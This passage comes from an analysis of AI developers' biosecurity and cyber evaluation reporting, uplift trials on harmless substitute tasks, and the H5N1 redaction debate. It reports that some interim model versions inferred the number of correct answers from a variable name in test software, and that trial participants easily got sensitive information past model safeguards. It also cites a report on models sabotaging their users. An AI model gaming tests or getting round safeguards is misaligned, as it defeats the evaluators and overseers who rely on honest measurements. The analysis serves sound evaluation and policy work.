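Such gaps can change what a reader concludes. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on the VCT, which suggested no progress, but it used an easier format in which the model picks one answer. When SecureBio tested both models in its recommended format, which requires the model to find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI disclosed the format it used, and SecureBio published its recommendation only later, so this was not concealment. Still, readers of the original report could not have known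 that the easier format might obscure an improvement.

### Two reports from autumn 2026

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) is considerably more informative about biology. OpenAI says it is looking for models that could help novices create known biological threats, and that it regards a lack of practical laboratory knowledge as one of the main obstacles novices face. It reports results from four tests of that knowledge. Because the model declined to answer some questions, OpenAI also calculated each score counting every refusal as correct.

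| Test | Questions | Threshold | Score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting (VCT) | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published protocols | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Hands-on knowledge, multiple choice | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

By STREAM's standards, this is good reporting in several respects. OpenAI gives the number and format of the questions, explains who wrote them, and derives each threshold from the performance of human experts. For the VCT, it now uses the format that SecureBio recommends. OpenAI also discloses how it handled refusals. It concluded that the model had passed three of the four thresholds, but the model passed the one for the multiple-choice test only after the adjustment for refusals. The scores before and after the adjustment correspond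 to 38 and 54 correct answers out of 60, so that result depends on 16 questions that the model did not fully answer.

OpenAI also disclosed a flaw in one of its tests. A protein-design task was meant to hide the number of correct options from the model, but some interim versions inferred it from a variable name in the test software. OpenAI is retiring the test.

The biology section still lacks two of the three things that no company provided in 2025. Its text contains no sample question, and OpenAI says only that it tried a variety of elicitation methods, including prompting and additional software "where relevant", although it lists the tools available to the model in some of the harder tests. The third gap has narrowed because OpenAI acknowledges that laboratory trials could change its conclusion. However, it does not say whether it set the thresholds before running the tests, which STREAM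 requires for full credit. OpenAI could publish all of this information with little risk if it redacted the sample question.

The cybersecurity section omits details for a clearer reason. OpenAI had the model attack a widely used browser and an operating system without expert guidance. It published how long the attacks took: 29 hours for a first success against the browser, and another 12 to adapt the attack to the official release. It withheld the product names and the details of the attacks because some systems might still be unpatched. Readers still learn how capable the model is, and the reason for withholding the details will no longer apply once those systems are patched.

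*Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) reproduces OpenAI's account of an exercise in which two experts in pandemic science used a version of GPT-6.2 without its usual refusals. They gave it minimal, open-ended prompts, as an attacker without specialist knowledge might, to see whether it would come up with dangerous ideas. OpenAI kept the details within the testing group, reasoning that specific findings could draw attention to harmful insights. It published only the experts' overall verdict that the model "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into new threats.

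STREAM does not cover exercises of this kind, and the Forum's tiers would permit the secrecy. But the verdict is a claim of inability, and some of the Forum's experts want the most openness about such claims. The contents of the session are hazardous to publish, because even a failed session might include ideas that the two experts recognised as half right, or comments on why an idea would not work. OpenAI could still publish how many hours the experts spent, how they judged whether an idea was new, and what verdict would have led it to add safeguards. The passage that Turner reproduces includes none of this, so readers cannot tell from it whether the experts spent an afternoon or a month on the exercise.

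### Private test sets

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) shows how a developer can report a meaningful score on questions that the public never sees. SecureBio has described the test publicly but has not released the full set of questions. The questions cover practical virology, often with images, and test knowledge that people learn in the lab and rarely write down. Expert virologists with internet access scored 22.1% on average on questions in their own specialities. SecureBio included methods with potential for misuse but left out overtly hazardous material, so a leak would do less harm than a leak of a test about weapons. This also makes the test a less direct measure of the danger.

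A private test owned by an independent organisation has an advantage over one that a company builds for itself, because several developers can use it. Ho and Berg complained that outsiders rarely knew how one company's model would do on another company's tests. With the VCT, outsiders can follow progress over time. OpenAI's o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%. SecureBio measured GPT-5.5 at 52.0% in April 2026, higher than any expert who had taken the test, and GPT-6 Astra later reached 57.8%. OpenAI has never published the multiple-choice test in the table above, which it owns and built with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, so nobody outside can say how a rival's model would compare unless OpenAI shares the questions.

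Reported scores for the same model on the same test can differ. OpenAI reported 55.8% and 63.1% for GPT-6 Astra on the VCT, depending on how it treated refusals. SecureBio's figure of 57.8% excludes the questions that the model refused and comes from a pre-release version. Excluding refusals can mislead if there are many of them. On a related SecureBio test about pathogens of particular concern, Claude Opus 4 outscored newer models but refused more than 90% of the questions, so its score is based on less than 10% of the test.

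Outsiders also cannot check a private answer key for errors. Scores on some public biology benchmarks have levelled off well below 100%, which McCaslin and colleagues cite as a sign that some official answers are wrong. With a private test, readers have to rely on the owner's description of how experts checked it, which is why nine of STREAM's criteria cover how a test is built and graded.

### Misuse risk and commercial sensitivity

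A developer may also remove text from a report it has already written. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 covers the risk that the model itself might undermine the organisations using it, rather than the risk of misuse, but it also states a redaction policy. Anthropic removes text that it expects would "directly increase misuse-related risk", and text that would reveal commercially sensitive or proprietary information without enough public benefit to justify it.

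The second ground for redaction requires a company to weigh its commercial interest against the public's interest in knowing, and companies are not neutral judges of that. Anthropic partly addresses this by giving access to the redacted text to its technical employees and to an internal team whose job is to challenge the report. It also promised access to some external reviewers. It asks all the reviewers to comment on whether the redactions were appropriate.

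Anthropic redacted an entire appendix, among other material, from its February 2026 *Risk Report*. The table of contents lists it as "[Appendix redacted]" and does not indicate its subject or which ground for redaction applies. Anthropic still published its overall judgements, rating the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons as very low but not negligible, and the risk from new types as low "but with substantial uncertainty".

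Other companies give similar reasons. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* mentions holding back details that could help people get round its safeguards. A visible redaction at least shows readers that something is missing, so they can ask the company or its reviewers about it. Most of the gaps that the STREAM comparison found in 2025 were unmarked, and a reader without a checklist would probably not have noticed them.

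### What silence reveals

Readers can try to infer from missing test details whether a model is dangerous. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 300 of every 1,000 new models have crossed a danger threshold, and that developers withhold test details for 80% of those 300 (240 models) and 10% of the other 700 (70 models). Of the 310 models with missing details, 240 have crossed the threshold, so missing details raise the probability that a model has crossed it from 30% to 77%.

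Suppose that developers also withhold details for commercial reasons, and that the rates, again invented, rise to 90% for models that have crossed the threshold and 50% for those that have not. Developers now withhold the details for 270 dangerous models and 350 others, so silence raises the probability only to 44%. The size of this increase depends on the ratio between the two rates, which fell from 8 to 1.8. A reader who sees detailed results can lower the estimate to about 9% in the first case and 8% in the second.

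Developers also withhold test results for commercial reasons, so readers cannot easily tell whether an omission hides a dangerous finding. This has some benefit, since an attacker looking for the most dangerous model learns less from a short report. But the public and other researchers learn less too, and a company with an alarming result can pass off its silence as ordinary business practice. If developers gave the reason for every redaction, the public, researchers and attackers could all more easily infer which models had dangerous results.

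A developer could prevent the inference by deciding before the test which details to withhold and keeping to that decision whatever the result. The two rates would then be equal, and silence would leave the estimate at 30%. This conflicts with the Forum's approach, in which eight items depend on the result. A fixed rule would also sometimes force a developer to publish something hazardous or withhold something harmless. That drawback is small for items that are never hazardous, such as the number of questions, the scoring range and the hours of elicitation, so developers could commit to publishing those every time.

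Readers have less need to infer a model's risk level from omissions when the developer announces it. OpenAI said it was treating GPT-6 Astra as "High" in biology and chemistry and "Critical", its top level, in cybersecurity. Omissions are then informative mainly about finer questions, such as how close the model came to the next threshold in biology. They are least informative when a company has published no test results at all, as Ho and Berg found for four of the eight companies in 2025. Such a company may be withholding a bad result, or it may never have run the test.

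## Why trials of AI assistance use harmless substitute tasks

Uplift trials measure what people can do with a model's advice, because a model's score on a set of questions does not show whether a person could use its answers. Someone who gets laboratory advice from a chatbot still has to follow it, and may misunderstand it or fail to notice that it is wrong.

For biological weapons, the most informative trial would ask people with and without AI to make one, but Bengio and colleagues warn that such a study might breach the Biological Weapons Convention. The legal limit is not entirely clear. The treaty bans agents of types and in quantities that have no peaceful or protective justification, so governments can lawfully study dangerous microbes to develop vaccines. A researcher might argue that measuring the risk from AI is protective too. But the volunteers would be producing an agent because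 it could serve as a weapon, and national laws on pathogens and state secrets would also apply, so few universities would want to test the question in court.

A trial with a real pathogen would be dangerous even if it were legal. Beginners make mistakes, and one mistake could start an outbreak. Any participant who succeeded would also leave knowing how to repeat the work, so the researchers would have added to the number of capable actors they were trying to estimate.

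Researchers use substitutes for dangerous tasks, such as making medicines or growing low-risk bacteria. A harmless task is legal and fairly safe, and researchers can publish what the participants did and how often they failed with much less worry. But readers have to judge how well success at the harmless task predicts success at the dangerous one.

Public studies compromise by having participants either plan something dangerous without carrying it out or do real laboratory work on something harmless.

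### Dangerous plans on paper

The first well-known studies examined plans. In January 2024 OpenAI published *Building an Early Warning System for LLM-Aided Biological Threat Creation*, in which 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students answered questions about creating a biological threat, some with GPT-4 and some with only the internet. GPT-4 raised the experts' accuracy by 0.88 points out of 10 and the students' by 0.25, but neither difference was statistically significant. In the red-team study that the research organisation RAND published the same month, 15 small teams wrote plans for an attack. The models, which RAND did not name, still refused some requests, and this may have hidden part of what they could do. Both studies tested models that are now several generations old, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

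Developers still run planning studies because they are quick. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), from the American AI company Reflection, describes a small trial in which novices planned how to reconstruct a virus that could be used as a weapon. Some used a pre-launch version of Beam, and others used Kimi K3, a Chinese model that was already available. Graders looked for 14 elements that a workable plan would need. Reflection acknowledges that the result was not statistically significant and that nobody tested the plans in a laboratory.

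Comparing a new model with an existing one makes sense if attackers already have the existing one, but it can hide a gradual increase in danger. If ten successive models each make success 10% more likely than the one before, no single release looks alarming, but people using the last model are 2.6 times as likely to succeed as people were before the first.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) found a much larger effect on a written task. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that non-experts who used leading models to write a procedure for a virology experiment had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one, compared with people who used only the internet. The 95% interval, roughly the range of values compatible with the data, was 2.8 to 7.9. The ratio of the odds is larger than the ratio of the success rates. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, 4.7 times the odds would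 mean that 54% of the AI group did, an uplift of 2.7.

Someone who writes a feasible plan may still fail to make the product, because they may not be able to handle the equipment, keep cells alive or work out why a step failed.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of laboratory skill, held from June to August 2025 in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Active Site, a research nonprofit, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. It randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Each person could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The AI group had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous questions about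 biology.

The participants attempted five tasks. Three of them, growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus, were the core of the trial because together they resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was harmless. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* explains that it cannot replicate by itself and that specialists generally consider it simpler to build than influenza. Participants received a goal and a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions. They had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and they could try as often as they liked. The staff who assessed their samples did not know which group each came from.

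Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the other group's, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are compatible with AI either cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it.

The interval is so wide because hardly anyone succeeded. Hong and colleagues chose the trial's size assuming that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would finish. They later calculated that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. By a standard formula, a 90% chance of detecting that change would have required about 430 people in each group.

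The team combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI made success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with about an 86% chance that AI helped at all. They devised this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they had registered in advance. But other results also suggest that AI helped. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. The researchers also split four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group than of the internet group reached the step. AI seems to have helped people get further without helping many more of them finish.

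Experts in the subject and superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction) had predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. The result surprised many of them, and it clearly showed that they had overestimated how many novices would succeed with AI. It did not show that they were wrong about the ratio between the groups, because their forecast implies an uplift of 2.25, which lies inside both of the intervals above.

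Judging from the participants' chat records, the models may not have helped more because they often recommended the wrong materials for assembling DNA, which a novice was unlikely to notice. Another possible reason is that two in five people in the AI group never uploaded a photograph, although a picture of a failed experiment can be easier to diagnose than a beginner's description. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

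### What the trial left out

Unlike a real attacker, participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and some tasks, especially assembling DNA, were easier than they would be in practice. The researchers also kept the tasks biologically separate, so that what a participant made in one task was of no use in the next. This was a sensible precaution, but it means that participants who completed the core tasks had succeeded at three separate exercises rather than one continuous project. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

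An advisory board of specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security commented on the design, assessed the ethical risks of publishing, and authorized publication. Two of the trial's funders, the Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio, each had a representative on the board. The Forum's members include companies whose models were used in the trial, and those companies benefit from a finding of little uplift. Hong and colleagues state that the funders had no authority over the trial's design or conduct. The team had also registered its main outcome before the participants started work, so neither a funder nor a researcher could replace it with a more favorable one without the change being noticeable.

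Because the tasks were harmless, the board could approve a very open report. Hong and colleagues published success rates for every task, their analysis plan and their statistical code. Few studies of catastrophic misuse give critics as much to check. A trial on a dangerous task would probably have produced a short summary at best.

### Much larger effects on a screen

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested novices with many of the same models and got a very different result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, 57 novices worked on problems they could solve at a computer, from multiple-choice questions about virology to design work that could take up to 13 hours. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts had also taken four of the tests, using the internet but no AI, and novices with AI outscored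 them on three.

The models working alone often did even better. When a novice gets help from a strong model but submits a worse answer than the model would have given, the novice may have asked the wrong question or overruled good advice. Zhang and colleagues also report that about 90% of participants had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

Their design was looser than Active Site's. Ten participants had no science background and alternated between working with and without AI. The other 47 had science and programming skills and typically did one long task each. A few people found some of the questions online, and the researchers relied on them not to look at the answers. On one of the hardest tasks, the researchers gave participants the key scientific paper at the start. This probably made the measured uplift smaller, because AI could have helped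 them find it.

These flaws are unlikely to explain the whole gap between 4.16 and 1.42. A more natural explanation is that the models could supply correct answers but not the practical skill novices needed to use them. Hong and colleagues suggest that beginners may learn tasks such as judging the health of cells by eye more easily from a demonstration than from text. The 4.16 figure also measures the accuracy of answers, while 1.42 measures the completion of laboratory tasks. Even so, with AI models of the same generation, the choice of substitute task appears to have changed the estimated uplift by a factor of almost three.

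### Choosing a substitute

A pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, shows how hard it is to choose a good task. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to get bacteria to make a harmless protein. All ten had the internet, and five also had OpenAI's o1 model. On the first attempt, one person in the internet-only group and three in the AI group completed all three days of work. After a second attempt, the totals were three and four. A chemical test found the protein in two of the internet-only group's samples and three of the AI group's, a difference of one person.

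Staff also helped participants who got stuck, which makes the comparison even less clear. Romero-Severson and colleagues present the study as practice for larger ones, and its most useful result is a list of requirements for a substitute task. Above all, the task must be safe even if a beginner makes a likely mistake. Next, it should be so hard that almost nobody can do it without AI, because otherwise AI has no room to improve the results. It should also resemble something the attacker in question would do, with equipment they could get.

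These requirements conflict. A task that closely resembles the dangerous one tends to be less safe, and a safe task that beginners can learn in a few days may be too easy. Romero-Severson and colleagues think finding a task with all the right properties would take an immense number of practice runs. They suggest starting with a representative task and making it artificially harder, for example by setting a short deadline or mislabelling some samples.

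A good task has to be nearly impossible without AI and reasonably achievable with it. The core tasks in the Active Site trial met the first condition, but they were almost as hard for the AI group as for the internet group. With nine successes in total, the researchers could not say much about the difference between the groups. Nobody can be sure that a task meets the second condition until the trial is under way, particularly with a new model.

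Romero-Severson and colleagues would deal with this by splitting a procedure into segments that people can attempt even if they failed the previous one. They also put less emphasis on statistical significance and more on watching how people use AI. In their early tests with volunteers, for instance, one version of ChatGPT kept generating instructions to press a red button on machines that had none. Such observations can show why a model fails, and they may stay useful for longer than a success rate, which the next model will make obsolete. But a government cannot learn from them how many more people could make a weapon with AI.

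### Few laboratory results for newer models

The models in these trials are now old. Companies launched four new leading models while the Active Site trial was running, according to a post on its lessons by METR (2026), an AI evaluation organisation that employs one of the trial's senior authors. Developers usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, but the trial took a team of four more than a year. It cost $1.9 million, which METR considers less of an obstacle than finding people who can run such a study. METR proposes running large trials about twice a year and using them to check whether the quicker tests are still informative.

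Laboratory studies were rare when Hong and colleagues published theirs, and the others were short or had no more than ten participants. There is even less laboratory evidence on the models of 2026. Reflection says its own laboratory trials of models more capable than Beam are at an early stage, and Active Site intends to repeat its study. Until someone publishes a comparable trial, the best measurement of laboratory uplift is from models that were leading in summer 2025.

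Developers have tested newer models mostly on how well they help people write plans. In a 33-person trial that Anthropic reported in 2026, biologists with doctorates wrote plans about catastrophic biological scenarios. Those with AI help scored 0.64 out of 1, while those with only the internet scored 0.37. The difference is substantial for people who already know the field, but none of the plans was fully workable.

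Trained biologists may be a greater concern than novices because they have less to learn before they become dangerous. There seems to be no public laboratory trial of AI uplift with experts. METR expects such trials to be considerably harder, since experts are difficult to recruit and success is hard to define when the task is to invent something new. It is also less obvious what harmless task would show that a team of experts could design a new weapon, whereas a novice can show basic skill on a harmless virus.

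### From the harmless task to the real one

Suppose that the models had not changed and that Active Site's estimate were exactly right for its own tasks. A government would still need to know the uplift on the dangerous task. One way to express the problem is

uplift on the real task = uplift on the substitute task × transfer factor

The transfer factor is 1 if AI helps equally with the real task and the substitute, above 1 if it helps more with the real task, and below 1 if it helps less. Nobody has measured it. For illustration, we assume that it lies between one third and three with 95% probability, and that it is as likely to be above 1 as below.

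Multiplying the ends of the two ranges would give 0.25 to 7.9, but this is too pessimistic, because both quantities would have to be extreme in the same direction. The usual method is to work with logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. On that scale, Active Site's interval of 0.74 to 2.62 extends about 0.63 on either side of its middle, and the range from one third to three extends 1.10. If the two uncertainties are independent, they combine as

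√(0.63² + 1.10²) = 1.27

Converting this back and centring it on 1.42 gives an interval from about 0.4 to 5.0, so AI might cut a novice's chance of success at the real task by more than half, or make it five times as high.

A trial with four times as many people would halve the first uncertainty, from 0.63 to about 0.32, but leave the second unchanged. The larger trial would therefore help little, as the table shows.

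| Size of the trial | Assumed range of the transfer factor | 95% interval for uplift on the real task |
|---|---|---|
| As run | Exactly 1 | 0.74 to 2.62 |
| As run | 1/3 to 3 | 0.4 to 5.0 |
| Four times larger | 1/3 to 3 | 0.45 to 4.5 |
| Infinitely large | 1/3 to 3 | 0.47 to 4.3 |
| As run | 2/3 to 1.5 | 0.67 to 3.0 |

Increasing the number of participants from 153 to about 600 barely narrows the interval, and even an infinite number would leave it almost as wide. Knowing the transfer factor to within 1.5 either way would narrow it more than any number of extra participants. If anything, the calculation overstates the benefit of a larger trial, because Active Site's interval already allows for some variation between laboratory tasks, which recruiting more people for the same five tasks would not reduce.

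The range from one third to three is an assumption, and readers can substitute their own. It does not seem absurdly wide, because the uplift differed by a factor of about 2.9 between on-screen and laboratory tasks. But the real task and Active Site's tasks both involve laboratory work, so they should have more in common than on-screen and laboratory tasks do. Within the Active Site trial, the AI group's success rate ranged from about 0.9 times the internet group's on one task to 1.5 times on another, and some of that variation was chance. Someone who thinks the dangerous task is much like the harmless ones could reasonably choose a narrower range.

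Whether results from a substitute task transfer to the real one should be easier to judge for cyberattacks than for biology. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a randomised trial for AISI in which 157 people attempted cybersecurity challenges between September 2025 and January 2026. A practice network can run the same software as a real company, so participants can attempt something close to a real attack without harming anyone. The network may still lack defenders who are watching for attacks, but researchers can add them in a later trial. Biologists cannot similarly make a harmless task more realistic in steps until it is nearly the real one.

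### Which way a substitute misleads

METR says nobody knows yet whether trials that use harmless tasks overestimate or underestimate the real uplift, and there are good arguments on both sides. Researchers therefore cannot yet correct for the bias.

Trials may underestimate the uplift from AI partly because the real task is longer. If AI makes each step 1.2 times as likely to succeed, and the steps are independent, it makes success 1.7 times as likely over three steps (1.2³) and 4.3 times as likely over eight. Trials also tend to leave out the research, planning and purchasing that precede laboratory work, and the on-screen results suggest that AI helps most with such tasks. A determined attacker could also spend longer than eight weeks, and could learn to use the models better than participants who had only four hours of training.

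A trial may also overestimate how much a model would help an attacker. Active Site's participants had a well-stocked laboratory and did not need to hide what they were doing. An attacker might be stuck for months on a practical problem that a chatbot can't solve, such as getting equipment, and better advice about later steps would make no difference. Models may also be less helpful with a rare pathogen than with the common procedures in a trial, because their training data contains less about it.

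However, the shortage of public information about dangerous tasks affects both groups. Active Site's internet group could watch videos of ordinary laboratory techniques and found them very useful. If no such videos exist for some step of the dangerous task, people without AI would do worse at it, and a model that could explain the step would provide more uplift than the trial measured. If the model can't explain it either, the uplift might disappear. The uplift on that step then depends on whether the model can work out what nobody has published, and researchers are reluctant to test that kind of ability openly.

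A ratio can also transfer poorly from a harmless task to a dangerous one when their success rates without AI differ. If AI raises success at the harmless task from 20% to 40%, the uplift is 2. If it raises success at the dangerous task from one person in 100,000 to five, the uplift is 5, but only four more people in every 100,000 can do it. Estimates of catastrophic risk depend more on the number of extra people than on the ratio, and a trial on a harmless task provides little evidence of how many people could do the dangerous task without AI.

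Researchers could narrow the disagreement by listing exactly how their harmless task differs from the dangerous one. But such a list would reveal which steps make the dangerous task difficult, so some of the information readers need to interpret an open trial is hazardous.

### What a closed trial could add

A government could run a trial in secret and publish only a summary. Its researchers would not have to justify their choice of task in print, so they could choose a harmless task that shares more of the difficult steps with the real task. They could use classified knowledge of past weapons programmes to decide which steps matter, and tell officials in detail where AI helped.

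Doing the real task in secret would still be unlawful, since the weapons treaties bind governments too. In 2001 *The New York Times* revealed that the Pentagon had secretly built a small germ factory from commercially available equipment, to find out whether a terrorist or a rogue state could do the same. Even that project used harmless microbes, and some arms control experts still objected because other countries cannot easily tell secret defensive work from preparation for an attack.

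Suitable participants are also hard to find for secret trials. People with security clearance are not typical novices, and clearing ordinary volunteers would take time and discourage many of them. The Los Alamos volunteers had never worked in a biology laboratory, but as employees of a national laboratory they were probably more comfortable with technical work than most people.

The public might learn very little from studies done in private. AISI has studied laboratory work this way, and its report describes the results in two sentences. AISI found that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks when they have an AI model, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. It does not give the number of participants, the success rate or the performance of people without AI, so readers cannot calculate how much the model helped. AISI withholds the details of high-risk tasks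 to prevent misuse, but a success rate or the number of participants would reveal little about a task. It says it hopes to publish more of this work.

The second finding also appears to conflict with the Active Site trial, where people who used AI more did no better at growing cells. AISI's tasks may have suited the models better. Or more persistent participants may have both asked more questions and succeeded more often, even if the AI did not help them. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right because they can examine Active Site's numbers but not AISI's.

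A closed trial would be more useful to the public if it measured the transfer factor. The same researchers could test people on a published harmless task and on a secret, more realistic one, then publish only the ratio of the realistic task's uplift to the harmless task's, with its margin of error. That ratio would not help anyone carry out the realistic task. A high ratio would create some attention hazard, because attackers would learn that AI is more useful than the open trials suggest, and the government would have to weigh that before publishing.

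Such a trial would need to be large. If it measured each uplift as imprecisely as Active Site did, and the errors were independent, the ratio would be uncertain by a factor of about 2.4 in either direction, hardly better than the assumed factor of three. Narrowing that to a factor of 1.5 would take about five times as many people, or roughly 750 for each task, though using the same people for both tasks might reduce that number. The secret task would still be a substitute, so some of the gap between it and a real weapon would remain unmeasured.

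## Pathogen research that is restricted or never published

A trial of laboratory skill, open or closed, can at best show how many more people could make a pathogen. The harm from releasing it is a separate term in the risk equation, which depends on how easily the pathogen spreads, how severe the illness is, and how well vaccines and drugs work against it. The direct way to learn any of this about an engineered pathogen is to make it and test it, which also produces much of the information an attacker would want.

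A textbook model of epidemics shows how these facts combine. Let R be the number of people each case infects on average when nobody is immune, and c the share of transmission that countermeasures prevent. If people mix at random, the share of the population that eventually catches the disease, z, is the solution of

z = 1 − e^(−R(1 − c)z)

and the number of deaths is the population × z × the share of infected people who die.

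Suppose, with invented numbers, that R is 2, meaning each case infects two others without countermeasures, and that 1% of infected people die. If countermeasures prevent 40% of transmission, each case infects 1.2 others, 31% of people catch the disease, and about 3,100 in every million die. If countermeasures prevent 60%, each case infects 0.8 others and the outbreak dies out. An error in the fatality rate changes the estimated deaths in proportion, but a modest error about countermeasures can change the prediction from a small cluster of cases to a catastrophe, or the reverse. The model is crude because it ignores changes in behavior, such as frightened people staying at home, but more realistic models depend on the same facts.

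Epidemiologists estimate how deadly and contagious natural diseases are by watching outbreaks. They can't do that for a pathogen that has never infected anyone, and figures borrowed from other pathogens can mislead. In early 2012, a World Health Organization (WHO) statement reprinted in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013) put the death rate among people with known H5N1 bird flu infections at about 60%. But H5N1 very rarely spread from person to person. Multiplying its death rate by the number of people ordinary flu infects gives a very high death toll, which is right only if the virus would stay equally lethal after adapting to people and if doctors had not missed many mild cases.

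### Two papers on bird flu

In autumn 2011, *Science* was reviewing a paper about the H5N1 flu virus from Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, and *Nature* was reviewing another from Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin. Both teams reported that the virus could become able to spread between mammals, which scientists had not known for certain. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded the work, and the government asked an independent committee, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, whether and how the journals should publish it.

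The NSABB unanimously recommended publishing the general conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. It had never made such a recommendation before. In 2005, it had reviewed papers on the reconstruction of the 1918 pandemic flu virus and supported open publication, according to its *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012).

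In Bostrom's terms, the board was willing to release an idea hazard but not a data hazard. Its members thought governments could act on the warning that such a virus was possible, even if they didn't know how the teams had made it. They acknowledged that scientists normally publish their methods so that others can repeat the work, but did not think doing so was responsible in this case.

The recommendation was not binding. The journals' editors agreed to consider leaving details out, but only if flu researchers and the laboratories that monitor outbreaks could still get the full results. Zimmer's *Should the new flu stay secret or does secrecy kill* quotes a statement in which the editors of *Science* argued that knowledge about the virus "could well be essential" for speeding up new treatments. In January 2012 leading flu researchers agreed to suspend the most worrying experiments for 60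 days, and later extended the pause.

### Why nobody could share the details selectively

The WHO brought 22 people to Geneva in February 2012, where they read the full and redacted versions of the papers under tight security. They considered who would qualify to see the redacted details, which organisation would decide, how to send the details safely to laboratories in many countries, and whether anyone could keep them confidential afterwards. They concluded that nobody could set up such a system quickly enough, and that redaction was therefore not viable for these two papers.

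Some participants also pointed out that the methods were not new, so a knowledgeable scientist could probably work out what was missing. This objection is more serious because a better system for sharing the details would not answer it. If the participants were right, redaction would keep the details only from less skilled readers. That might still be worthwhile, since those readers may include the people in the "Goldilocks zone".

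Withholding the details could also have damaged international cooperation. Countries where H5N1 circulates send virus samples to foreign laboratories and, under an agreement WHO members adopted in 2011, expect to share in the benefits. The advisory board later worried that other countries would see the United States as holding back information that could protect them.

### The reversal

The board met again in late March to consider revised versions of both papers. It heard clarifications from the authors, unpublished data about the virus in nature, and a classified security briefing. It unanimously supported publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. By 12 votes to 6, it also supported publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific corrections.

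The majority no longer thought that the papers would help anyone cause harm in the near term, because the altered viruses did not appear to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. It also thought the findings could help laboratories recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses. The six dissenters considered Fouchier's revised paper "immediately and directly enabling". They doubted that natural viruses would evolve as the laboratory ones had, and feared that laboratories monitoring wild viruses would look for the wrong changes. They also said existing monitoring was too slow to catch a highly transmissible flu virus before it spread.

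The dissenters seem to have had the better argument on monitoring, since a list of warning signs is of limited use if the monitoring system will probably detect them too late. The majority's case was stronger on cooperation, and the dissenters accepted that cooperation was important in general. The lack of a middle course probably influenced the board too. When the board asked at its March meeting about progress on a system of controlled access, it learned that the government was still looking for one. Outsiders cannot tell how much weight the board gave to the classified briefing.

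The US government accepted the advice in April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, after the Dutch government had granted an export licence for it. The blog emptywheel's conclusion that the board's fears had been "entirely unfounded" does not follow from the papers' publication or from the absence of an attack since then. If the papers had added a one-in-a-thousand chance of an attack each year, fourteen years without one would still have been about 98.6% likely.

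The papers were less useful for estimating harm than the dispute might suggest. The WHO meeting noted that the studies were proofs of concept, not designed to measure how easily the altered viruses spread or how severe the resulting disease was. The results also did not indicate how likely such changes were in nature. The NSABB added that results in animals may not apply to people. Even a reader with both complete papers would therefore have had to guess R and the fatality rate in humans, the two quantities that matter most.

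In its November 2012 report, the board complained that governments had no option between letting everyone see a result and classifying it. It suggested delaying some findings until countermeasures were widely available. It also repeated its view that reviewers should look for hazards while scientists are still planning a project.

### From review to prohibition

US policy has since moved in that direction, from controlling papers to controlling experiments. Someone can later release the results withheld from a redacted paper or show them to a reviewer, but an experiment that nobody does produces no results to leak or check.

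In March 2012 the US government told its agencies to review their research on certain dangerous pathogens and toxins for potential misuse. In October 2014, after safety lapses at federal laboratories, it paused new funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. Such experiments are often called gain-of-function research, because the pathogen gains an ability. The pause lasted until December 2017, when the health department introduced a special review for proposals that might create an enhanced pandemic pathogen. In testimony to the US Senate, Wolinetz (2024) described the American approach as "evolving in real-time as new threats emerge".

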